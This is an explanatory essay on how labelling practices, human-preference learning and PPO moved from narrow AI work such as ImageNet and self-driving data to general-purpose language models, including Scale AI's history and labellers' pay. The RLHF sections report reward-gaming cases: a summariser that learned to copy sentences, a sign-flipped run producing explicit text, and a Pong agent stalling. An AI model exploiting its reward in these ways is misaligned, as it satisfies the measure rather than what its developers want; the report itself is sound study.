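# How practices from narrow AI projects transfer to early attempts at general AI

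## Narrow projects, general projects and what passes between them

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence for one task or field, such as speech recognition, the board game Go or driving. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people over a very broad range of tasks. Most researchers have worked on narrow systems, and that work developed many of the field's practices, such as ways to collect and label data, measure progress and keep a large training job running. Early attempts at general AI adopted many of these practices. These attempts range from Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge that Doug Lenat began in 1984, to the first general-purpose models of DeepMind and OpenAI, laboratories founded in 2010 and 2015 with AGI as their stated aim.

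### Narrow and general

Goertzel (2007), a researcher who did much to promote work on AGI, believes he picked up the phrase "narrow AI" from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. A common example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, point out that it might also have beaten him at multiplication, but at little else. Researchers chose such tasks deliberately. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a game's rules limit its scope enough to make it a better first subject than the whole of reality.

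Definitions of AGI vary more. Wang and Goertzel describe a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and vision. Each is worth 10 per cent of the total score, so a program with flawless mathematics and no other ability would score 10 per cent.

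An AI system's breadth is separate from its skill. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser notes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Researchers also disagree on how to grade breadth. Morris and colleagues, who reviewed nine definitions in 2023, used two grades, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the more radical objection that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so people are a poor standard for generality.

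Whether anyone has now built AGI depends heavily on these choices. Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (February 2026). That September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. A history of the early attempts can leave the dispute open, because a project counts as an attempt if it aimed to build AGI, whether or not it succeeded.

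### Counting the attempts

The two main surveys of such projects also select them by aim. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to list every active AGI project in the world from openly published information, and found 45. For the 2020 update, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum counted a project if it called itself an AGI project or was trying to build something that would qualify as AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. It also had to show some activity in the preceding three years, even if only a blog post. They found 72 projects, including Cyc, DeepMind and OpenAI.

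The count rose from 45 to 72 almost entirely because of better searching. Of the 39 names new to the second survey, 24 belonged to projects that were already active in 2017 but that Baum had missed. Adding those and one other late discovery brings the count for 2017 to 70. Most of the new names came from searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Fitzgerald and colleagues treat even 72 as a lower bound.

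They also left out groups that worked only on deep learning (training large, many-layered neural networks) unless those groups said they were aiming at AGI. There were too many to examine one by one. The rule is sensible, but it makes inclusion depend on how groups describe themselves. It could exclude a company laboratory that was improving very general methods without mentioning AGI, yet include a few enthusiasts with a website and some code. The largest projects had more than 100 times the full-time staff of the smallest.

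### How neural networks learn

Most of the practices that later passed into general projects concern neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, engineers feed it an example, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. They repeat this over a great many examples instead of writing the rules by hand.

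Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next piece. Since the text itself contains the answer, nobody has to label anything, and the training data can be enormous. Fine-tuning trains the same model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as novels or good answers to questions.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. In Go the reward is easy to define because the rules determine who won, but no such rule determines whether a summary of a newspaper article is good. One solution, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is to ask people which of several summaries they prefer, train a second network (a reward model) to predict their choices, and use its predictions as the reward.

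Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used all of these stages in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They started from GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model trained on web pages. For their experiments on style, they fine-tuned it on books, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human choices.

### Models, techniques and practices

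Three things in the same experiment can move from one project to another. One is GPT-2, a trained model that can be shared as a file and run by someone who doesn't know how its makers produced it. Another is the reinforcement learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a technique its inventors published in 2017. A competent outsider could write a version from their description.

A practice is a repeatable way of working. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers, who were paid to judge texts, to pick the best of four samples because they had found that people gave inconsistent absolute scores. They gave the labelling company written instructions and about 100 worked examples. They also sent 5 per cent of the questions to five labellers each to see how much the answers agreed. Some of this is written down, which makes it close to technique. But part of any practice is tacit knowledge,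 meaning skill that people haven't written down, such as a sense of which instructions labellers will misread.

A general AI project can adopt a practice from a narrow one even when it has no use for the narrow project's model. Data scientists in banks and insurance companies often test a forecasting model only on data from after the period it learned from, so that it cannot have seen the answers. In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) proposes borrowing this routine, almost unchanged, to test a candidate AGI. Hawkins would train it only on material from before the Bitcoin white paper, give it the earlier research that paper drew on, and see whether it can produce equivalent work.

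Researchers who study firms have long asked how easily know-how moves. *Knowledge and Organization* describes two bodies of research on this that are rarely connected. In one, knowledge is "sticky", and a company struggles to pass it from its research laboratory to its own engineers. In the other, it is "leaky" and escapes to competitors. Whether two teams work for the same company or for rivals is therefore weak evidence of whether they shared a practice.

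### The channels

A channel is the route by which a practice reaches a new project. *Knowledge transfer in organizations* (Argote and Fahrenkopf, 2016) groups these routes under members, tasks, tools and networks. A slightly finer list is more useful for AI projects, and most of the examples come from the 2019 experiment.

- People. Paul Christiano was the first author of a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences in simple simulated environments. He was also one of the authors who applied the idea to language in 2019.
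- Code. Ziegler and colleagues trained their model with PPO2, an existing implementation of PPO from 2017. OpenAI also used PPO for its system that played the video game Dota 2.
- Hardware. Manufacturers developed graphics chips for video games. Researchers in image recognition trained neural networks on them, and the builders of language models followed.
- Suppliers. The human choices came from Scale AI, a labelling company that had also worked for developers of self-driving cars.
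- Publications. To stop the model drifting into nonsense in pursuit of reward, the OpenAI team penalised it for moving too far from its pretrained version. They took this from papers by Jaques and colleagues, who had earlier trained a system with rewards based on music theory.
- Shared tests. The team tried out its summaries on a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles that researchers in automatic summarisation already used.

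### What counts as evidence

Each channel leaves traces, but some are stronger evidence of transfer than others. Shared code is strong evidence, since two teams rarely write the same program independently. Shared machines are much weaker evidence, because a team can rent the same chips and use them quite differently. A shared supplier shows that the same company did both jobs, though it may have used different workers and instructions. People who worked on both projects could have brought a practice with them, but their presence alone doesn't show that they did.

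A citation proves that the authors knew of the earlier work by the time they wrote their paper, but they may have found it only after finishing their own work. An explicit statement that they followed someone's method is better evidence of influence, and Ziegler and colleagues make one about Christiano's 2017 paper. Their case is unusually well documented, since there is also a shared author, borrowed code and a named supplier. For tacit knowledge, the best evidence is often a participant's testimony, though memories fade and participants have reputations to protect.

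The evidence is often unavailable. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no code online for 34 of their 72 projects, and five more released it only on request. For those 34, an outsider cannot compare programs and has to rely on what the developers chose to publish or say.

Even good evidence of transfer can mislead, because two teams may arrive at the same practice independently and the later one can then look like a borrower. Ziegler and colleagues note that, in the same year as their own work, Böhm and colleagues also trained a reward function on human evaluations of summaries and optimised it with reinforcement learning. Had one paper appeared a year after the other, a historian might easily have concluded that the later team borrowed the method.

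The second trap is that most of the history comes from successful projects. By 2020, 12 of the 45 projects in Baum's original list were inactive. Some closed when their leaders left or retired; Microsoft bought one, Maluuba, and dissolved it. Inactive projects publish few retrospectives, so there is mostly no record of the practices they borrowed without benefit. Anyone who looks only at OpenAI and DeepMind will see borrowed practices followed by success, and will know little about how often the same practices failed to help other projects.

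Another question is whether the general project would have found the practice anyway. Böhm's work suggests that more than one group could have learned from human judgements of summaries in 2019, so the route through Christiano probably affected when OpenAI did it more than whether anyone would. The answer may differ for a practice that takes expensive experience to acquire, such as running one training job across thousands of processors for months. A general project could learn this on its own, but it would have to pay for its own mistakes. In many cases, the evidence can support at most the claim that a transfer saved time or money.

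### The early case against

In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that much of the field assumes solving small problems in isolation contributes significantly to building a real mind. They thought this was true to an extent, but much less so than their colleagues believed. They argued that the best way to build one faculty by itself is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system.

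Methods from narrow AI may not transfer directly to general AI. A chess program, for example, deals with a few kinds of piece in precisely specified arrangements, and its designers can exploit that predictability. Pennachin and Goertzel understood intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, where such shortcuts stop working. In their own project, Novamente, they tried to combine ideas from several branches of AI and found that they could not simply combine them unchanged. Most of the ideas had to be "reinvented".

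That is suggestive, but it comes from an unfinished system. Pennachin and Goertzel admitted that none of the approaches in their book had yet succeeded, and that AGI might arrive by methods unrelated to any of them. Musser reports what amounts to a later counterexample from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word is a narrow task like any other, but doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters it can take on an unlimited range of other tasks. Goertzel is not convinced that the result is general intelligence. He finds that GPT-6 Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Still, language models can now handle a much wider range of tasks than the 2007 argument would lead one to expect from training on a single objective.

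Pennachin and Goertzel's argument is about the parts of a mind. A labelling routine or a method for restarting a crashed training run does not have to fit inside the finished system, so one could accept their whole argument and still expect practices to transfer. But practices can also depend on narrowness. The simplest way to check labellers is to slip in questions with known answers, which works well if the question is whether a photograph contains a bicycle. In the 2019 experiment, the researchers judged summaries and the sentiment of short texts themselves, choosing the best of four each time. They agreed with one another only about 60 per cent of the time, which made the labellers' work harder to check.

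## From labelling street images to rating chatbot answers

Paid labelling follows a fairly standard procedure. The client writes instructions, tests workers on them, gives each item to several people and compares their answers. It also mixes in items with known answers and pays someone to review the results. Researchers in image recognition developed much of this procedure on photographs of cats and bottles. Labelling companies then adapted it to street scenes for self-driving cars, and by 2019 one of them, Scale AI, was using it on text for OpenAI.

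### ImageNet's voting rule

According to *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023), Fei-Fei Li, then a professor at Princeton, suspected in 2007 that image-recognition networks needed millions of labelled photographs instead of tens of thousands. She started ImageNet, a collection meant to cover most English nouns. In *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, Li (2010) calculated that the labelling would take about 19 years of uninterrupted labour, assuming 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate images in each, three people per image and a speed of two images a second.

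In the summer of 2008 Li's team discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can pay strangers to do small tasks. ImageNet grew from nothing that July to 3 million images in December and 11 million by April 2010. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) puts the workforce at 49,000 people from 167 countries. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

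*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how workers checked images against a given category instead of naming what they saw. The team first typed each category's name into several search engines, whose results were only about 10 per cent accurate. Workers then saw a batch of these images with a definition of the category, and clicked on the ones that fitted it. Some workers skipped the definition, which could ruin a category such as "keyboard" in the sense of a holder with hooks for keys, so the team added a quiz.

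Several people judged each image independently. A fixed majority would have bought too many votes on easy categories or too few on hard ones. Instead, at least ten people voted on a sample of images from each category, and the team used their votes to estimate how likely an image was to be correct after any combination of yes and no. For every other image in the category, the system collected votes until that likelihood passed a set threshold. The estimates for cats and Burmese cats differed considerably:

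| Votes | Cat | Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 0 no | 85% | 69% |
| 2 yes, 0 no | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes, 0 no | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |

A separate group checked a sample of the finished categories and found that 99.7 per cent of the images were correct. Russakovsky's team found the same rate in 1,500 images from ImageNet's annual contest. Both figures cover only images that passed the vote, not good ones that workers wrongly rejected. The procedure could also discard its hardest material. In some categories workers never reached a majority on any image, and Deng and colleagues concluded that pictures could not easily illustrate them.

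### Checking the checkers

Voting suits yes-or-no questions better than box drawing, because two people will rarely draw the same box round the same raccoon. Su, Deng and Li (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Visual Object Detection*, therefore divided the job among three workers. One drew a single box, another judged whether it was tight enough, and a third looked for raccoons that still lacked one. New workers read illustrated rules and took a test with instant feedback on mistakes such as leaving a paw outside the box. Reviewers also took a test, and the system kept checking their work by planting good and bad boxes in their batches. The researchers made the bad boxes at almost no cost by altering good ones.

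Su and colleagues estimated that having two people draw every box would have cost at least 33 per cent more than drawing each box once and reviewing it. Drawing a box took 51 seconds on average, judging one took 22, and looking for missing ones took 15. Rejecting bad work did most to keep the quality high. Training helped a little, as reviewers accepted 62 per cent of the 6,861 boxes, compared with 58 per cent when the team left it out.

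Planted items can take up a good deal of paid time. For *LSUN* (2015), a later image collection, each batch contained 55 planted items and 150 real images. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) traces the three basic checks (planted items, grading by other workers and several answers per item) to a 2008 paper by Sorokin and Forsyth, where any labelling company could read how to do them.

### What driving added

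Carmakers and technology firms began to buy labelled street images in bulk around 2017. Schmidt (2019), in *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data*, interviewed the heads of six labelling platforms and five workers about the new trade. Boxes round individual objects were especially common, as were outlines that together covered every pixel in the image. Outlining a whole image could take one person two hours. Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Workers had to mark the vehicles and people in these point clouds too.

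The new customers also shifted responsibility for quality from the client to the labelling firm. On Mechanical Turk the client wrote the task, built the tools, picked the workers and checked their answers, as Li's team had done. Schmidt found that the general platforms could not deliver the accuracy that carmakers needed. Specialist firms, including Scale AI, Mighty AI and Hive, guaranteed more than 99 per cent accuracy and took on the training, software and review. At Scale, software produced the first labels and workers corrected them, according to Turing Post. The company charged by the volume of images, video and 3D maps, according to Sacra's market-research profile, *Scale*.

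Rare cases kept adding to the work. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the street. Dzieza writes that the car's software avoided cyclists and pedestrians but could not classify someone who resembled both. For labellers, each odd case tends to produce another rule. Workers who had to mark people directing traffic wondered whether to include those eating lunch on the pavement. When Dzieza signed up for Remotasks, Scale's website for workers, the instructions for a clothing task had grown to 43 pages. They required labels on leggings but not tights, and on costumes but not armour.

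The platform heads expected that judging decisions a car's software had already made in traffic would become more important than drawing boxes. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), whose study covered virtual assistants and self-driving vehicles, also found that platform workers both prepared data for AI systems and verified their output. Rating a machine's output was therefore familiar work before chatbots greatly increased the amount of it.

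### Scale's move into text

Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded Scale in 2016 to sell many kinds of human labour to software developers, and later narrowed its focus to images and sensor data. By 2018 its customers included GM Cruise, Lyft and Zoox. In 2019 a user of the forum Hacker News predicted that the self-driving bubble would deflate and leave Scale with a business that anyone could copy. Wang responded to a similar doubt by saying that driving was one of many uses for labelled data, and that it would need labels for a very long time.

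The self-driving market shrank. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, while Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving units, according to Sacra's *Scale pivoted from AV to LLMs*. Another Sacra profile, *Scale's AV Reliance and Pivot*, says this hurt Scale's driving business in 2022 and 2023. In January 2023 Scale laid off a fifth of its staff, which VentureBeat's *AI may be red hot but Scale AI layoffs send shivers* put at 700. Wang gave a broader reason for the layoffs, reported in Business Standard's *We are laying off 20% of workforce* (2023). He said he had hired for growth he expected to continue and had failed to predict the change in the economy. By then Scale had also expanded into e-commerce, insurance and government work, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

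Scale was rating text before the slump, having supplied the labellers for Ziegler and colleagues' experiments in 2019. Droege (2026) writes in *Ten Years of Scale* that the company also worked on InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, a full year before ChatGPT appeared. Falling demand from carmakers probably made text more important to Scale, but it cannot explain why the company began this work, since Scale already had OpenAI as a customer and some experience with text.

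Scale's field chief technology officer, Vijay Karunamurthy, says in Fast Company Middle East's *How Scale became the go-to company for AI training* that data pipelines from the company's years of work on self-driving cars powered much of the later boom in generative AI. Scale has an interest in making this claim, but workers' accounts support part of it. Dzieza found that Remotasks offered both image labelling and chatbot training, and that workers had to take courses and pass exams to reach the paid tasks. A Kenyan worker he calls Victor had spent 36 hours labelling elbows, knees and heads in photographs of crowds. Victor had also followed instructions nearly identical to OpenAI's, so he had probably helped to train ChatGPT without knowing it.

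Sama, an outsourcing firm that employed people in Kenya, made a similar move. Schmidt listed it, under its earlier name Samasource, among the older labelling firms seeking business from carmakers. Sama later labelled toxic text so that ChatGPT could learn to recognise it. The work still meant sorting items into categories, so it was much closer to labelling images for ImageNet than to choosing the better of two answers.

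### Items without a right answer

Written instructions, entrance exams and review needed fairly little change for text. Voting and planted items were harder to transfer because they depended on each question having a right answer. If one person in five disagrees about whether a photograph shows a cat, that person is probably wrong, but someone who disagrees about which of two summaries is better may prefer a shorter summary. Taking the majority vote then discards information about what people want. A supplier also can't sensibly promise 99 per cent accuracy on questions that divided OpenAI's own researchers.

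Image researchers had faced this problem earlier, with qualities such as whether a face was smiling. According to *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision*, Parikh and Grauman proposed comparisons in 2011, and Kovashka and colleagues then asked workers which of two images had more of a quality. People find this easier than deciding whether a faint smile counts as a smile. OpenAI's 2019 experiment also used comparisons, but it followed Christiano's work on preferences, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the method came from image labelling.

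Asking labellers to compare items reduces disagreement but doesn't remove it. In 2013 Kovashka and Grauman found that people still disagreed on relative labels, and built a separate model of how each labeller understood a word. Later they also asked people for their reasons. One worker called a rubber boot ornate because its flower print was unusual for a boot. Another said a very similar boot was not ornate, because its camouflage print was part of the boot rather than something added to it. Both workers answered carefully, but a reward model trained on their pooled choices cannot satisfy both.

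Planted test questions can still catch people who click at random. For text, though, they only work if nearly everyone would choose the same answer, and workers can easily spot a comparison that obvious. Larlus and colleagues studied a similar trade-off in 2014 for difficult image tasks, such as telling one kind of bird from another. Workers recognise test questions that are too easy, but honest workers fail ones that are too hard.

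Rewarding people for agreement can also skew their answers. In the ESP game, an online labelling game from the mid-2000s, two players typed words for the same image and scored when their words matched. Deng and colleagues found that the labels tended to be words like "bird" rather than "sparrow", because the fast pace favoured the first word that came to mind. Raters whose pay depended on matching their colleagues would likewise have a reason to choose the answer they expected others to choose.

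Text also made one kind of cheating much easier. A client may pay for an answer written by a person, but the worker can generate it with ChatGPT in seconds. Outlier, the platform where Scale now does most of its language-model work, has had to introduce measures against this.

### Pay and working conditions

Dzieza spoke to more than two dozen labellers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared losing access to work. One had earned about $10 for eight hours spent labelling a few seconds of street footage. Remotasks at first paid Kenyans roughly $5 to $10 an hour, but by early 2023 those he interviewed were earning $1 to $3. Workers in the United States generally earned $10 to $25. Scale replied that its economists consider the skills a project needs and the local cost of living, among other factors, "to ensure fair and competitive compensation".

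The work was also irregular. Labellers might spend hours on instructions and unpaid training, complete a dozen tasks and then find that the project had ended. Victor woke every three hours at night to check for new work. Engineers and suppliers said the work was irregular because a laboratory developing a model may want thousands of labellers for some months and then only a few hundred.

Chatbot work tended to pay better, but pay depended heavily on where the worker lived. A woman in Texas earned about $14 an hour, plus bonuses, for talking all day to Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot. Victor got about $3 an hour for what was probably ChatGPT work. Early in 2023, *Time* reported that Sama's workers earned less than $2 an hour for labelling toxic content, and the article angered Kenyan labellers in a WhatsApp group. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025)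 quotes a newspaper investigation that places people who moderate chatbots' answers in the middle of the supply chain, earning more than labellers in Nairobi or Bogota but far less than the engineers who design the models.

Even when the work was for self-driving cars, many people took up labelling because of economic hardship. Schmidt found that hundreds of thousands of Venezuelans joined the labelling platforms in 2018, and that they made up 75 per cent of the workers on some of them. Many had been middle class before their country's economy collapsed, according to Freethink's *In the midst of a crisis, Venezuelans are training self-driving cars*. Schmidt thought conditions at the specialist platforms were better in some respects than on Mechanical Turk, because workers dealt with one operator that paid reliably. But all five workers he interviewed came from Mighty AI's platform, which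 had also been the most open and supportive towards his study, so his view may be too favourable.

Better-paid work did not end the complaints. Outlier's freelancers objected to unpredictable assignments and rates, and to support staff who were hard to reach about missing payments. The platform's general manager, Xiaote Zhu, called such problems common for any fast-growing platform. She said Outlier now resolved 90 per cent of pay queries within three days and displayed pay rates during tasks.

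### Experts, and Meta's stake in Scale

Checking an answer about nuclear physics takes knowledge that most people lack, unlike recognising a cat. As models improved, laboratories needed raters who could still find the models' mistakes. By late 2024 Outlier was advertising for people who knew physics, law or Norwegian, and Scale was at times recruiting scholars with doctorates and winners of international mathematics competitions. Zhu said Outlier had paid hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of thousands of freelancers in about a year. Scale kept Remotasks mainly for images and driving.

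Newer firms, including Mercor and Handshake, grew on the same demand. *The Invisible Labor of AI*, an Online Journalism Awards entry for Dzieza's later reporting, calls them "arguably the only businesses making real money from AI", which overlooks the chipmakers. The firms' experts may not have long careers in this work. According to Longreads' summary of another Dzieza article, each gig lasts only until machines can mimic the skill, while a person needs years to acquire a new one.

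Some experts now build tasks instead of judging answers. One might set up a mock accounting system with books to reconcile, and write a program that checks the result. A model can then practise on the task by reinforcement learning, without anyone rating each attempt. Turing Post lists the ability to generate and validate reinforcement learning data among the things that now distinguish suppliers. Tasks like this have a right answer, as image labelling did, so some of ImageNet's checks become useful again. For instance, a reviewer can plant a wrong solution to see whether the checking program rejects it.

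In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale, and Wang left to lead Meta's AI work. Google, which had been Scale's largest customer, soon planned to cut ties, and OpenAI was winding down its work with the company, according to press reports that Turing Post cites. Labelling instructions can reveal much about a system in development, so clients insist on secrecy. Scale could serve rival laboratories partly because none of them owned a large share of it. In July Scale cut 200 employees (about 14 per cent of its staff) and 500 contractors, according to LayoffCheck's *Scale AI Layoffs*.

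Scale has since relied more on government customers. In May 2026 it said the Pentagon had expanded their agreement from $100 million to $500 million. That month Droege, who had succeeded Wang as chief executive, claimed that in ten years Scale had supplied 15 billion human decisions and paid contributors over $1 billion. If both totals cover the same work, contributors earned about seven cents per decision.

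## Learning from human preferences, from Atari games to ChatGPT

Many tasks are easy to judge but hard to define. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Anyone can see whether it has succeeded, but it isn't clear how to define success in terms of the robot's sensors. Their solution was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they tried on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI applied the method to short texts in 2019, to summaries in 2020 and to instructions of almost any kind in 2022, and used it to train ChatGPT. The algorithm changed fairly little over those five years, but the researchers had to rethink how they worked with labellers.

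### Backflips and video games

OpenAI and DeepMind collaborated on the 2017 project. A simulated robot or game-playing program starts by acting at random. A person watches two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or say that no comparison is possible, in which case the system discards the pair. A reward model learns from these choices while the program trains on the reward model's latest scores, so people keep judging the program's current behaviour.

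The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers judged about 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated practice. They also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

Most of the tests used games and robot tasks that already had a score. The team hid the score from the learning program and used it only to check the results. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then spent three to five seconds judging each pair of clips. On eight robot tasks, 700 judgements were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the real score. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 judgements per game, the program improved on most of the seven games, but it never beat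 the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a standard algorithm that learned from the score. That algorithm rarely overtook a car by chance and so had little to learn from, while the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

Human judgement was cheap enough for this to be practical. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 judgements cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

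Akrour and colleagues had already trained programs on human preferences by 2012, though on much simpler tasks, and the 2017 team said it followed their approach. Amodei, a co-author of the 2017 paper who now runs the AI company Anthropic, describes himself on his website as a co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is fair if it means the version for deep neural networks.

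### Turning choices into a reward

The reward model gives each clip or text a score, r. The predicted probability that a person will prefer A to B depends on the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the probability that the person prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73 per cent. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same answer.

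| Gap between A's score and B's | Probability that a person prefers A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Bradley and Terry published this model of choice in 1952. Elo chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

The scores start out as guesses, and training corrects them. If the person in the example chose B, which the model had given a probability of only 27 per cent, the error is the negative logarithm of 0.27, about 1.31. If the person chose A, the error would be 0.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average error, which means raising B's score relative to A's if the person chose B. Christiano's team also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. This keeps the predicted probability at or below 95 per cent, so a single mistaken answer has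 less effect on training.

With language models, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted this score with their penalty for drifting from the pretrained version:

R = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

In this formula, p_new is the probability that the model in training would write a given text, p_old is the probability that the original model would write it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.05 and a summary scores 2, but the new model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write it. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the penalty is about 0.35 and the summary's final score is about 1.65. In a test without the penalty, a model trained to write positive text produced phrases such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

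A programming error once reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to get the lowest ratings. The error also reversed the sign of the penalty, which made the accident worse because the model kept writing natural English. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and did not notice until training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a run that was going wrong, as workers in Toyota's factories can stop the production line by pulling the Andon cord.

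### Proximal policy optimization

A reward model only scores behaviour, so a separate reinforcement learning algorithm has to change it. For OpenAI's language models, this was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The language model writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO compares each score with a predicted score. It then makes the choices behind answers that beat the prediction more likely and the others less likely.

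The difficulty is deciding how much each update should change the model. The answers came from the model before the update, so they become a poor guide once it has changed a lot. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a simple limit. For each choice, PPO divides the new probability by the old one, and it gives no further credit once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. Suppose the model had a 10 per cent chance of using a certain word, the word worked out well, and the band is 20 per cent either way. PPO raises the probability, but gives no credit for increases beyond 12 per cent until the model has written a new batch of answers.

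PPO's band limits how far the model moves in one update, while the penalty for drifting depends on how far it has moved from the original model in total. Even within the band, many small updates could make a fluent model incoherent.

PPO's inventors first tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano's team, whose paper came out a month before PPO's, ran their preference experiments on similar tasks but used other algorithms, A2C for the games and TRPO for the robots. TRPO also limits the size of each update but needs more computation, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO as an approximation of TRPO that needs less. When Ziegler's team trained language models in 2019, they combined PPO with learning from human preferences, two practices that other researchers had developed separately on much the same toy problems.

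### The models that learned to copy

Changing a text's style was easy. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to those of the original model 88 per cent of the time for cheerful text and 86 per cent of the time for vivid description. More comparisons made little difference.

For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 judgements, and the resulting model mostly copied from the text. It lifted whole sentences 71 per cent of the time on posts from the discussion site Reddit and 98 per cent of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news. They slightly preferred an even cruder method to the model, which was to use the first three sentences of the text as the summary.

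The model learned to copy because labellers rewarded copying, though this was not quite what the researchers wanted. Labellers rewarded it partly because the researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model, 29 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 19 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. Copying is also quick to check, so labellers who looked mainly for that could get through more work.

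A lesson from Atari may have made things worse. In 2017 Christiano's team found that people needed to keep judging the program's newest behaviour during training. When the team collected all the judgements at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Ziegler's team likewise collected judgements on summaries throughout training, and expected this to be crucial. So Scale had to return answers very quickly, and by the time it identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that worker's choices.

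Scale's usual planted test questions also became less reliable. They used text from the original model, so as training changed the new model's writing, labelers could tell the test questions from the real ones. Constant feedback had worked well with two-second clips, but reading and comparing four summaries is slower and more subjective. The researchers concluded that poor data was probably what limited their results, and planned to collect judgements in batches.

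### Closer contact with labellers

In OpenAI's next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues sent labellers large batches of paired summaries and retrained the models between batches. They also worked much more closely with the labellers. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and argued about the hard ones, then wrote the instructions. During paid training, new labellers could see which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later they could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours or discuss disagreements by video call. The team paid by the hour, kept the good labellers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

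In one particularly sensible change to the task, labellers had to write down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the original post. Someone who already knows the story can easily miss that a summary is ambiguous.

The labellers chose the same summary as the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, when people chose among four texts instead of two. The researchers agreed about 95 per cent of the time on comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that discussion can settle many disagreements, although people may also give way to a confident colleague.

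The team largely gave up the voting that had worked for ImageNet. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, but the team usually spent the money on three different comparisons instead. Discarding the choices of labellers who often disagreed with the researchers didn't improve the reward model.

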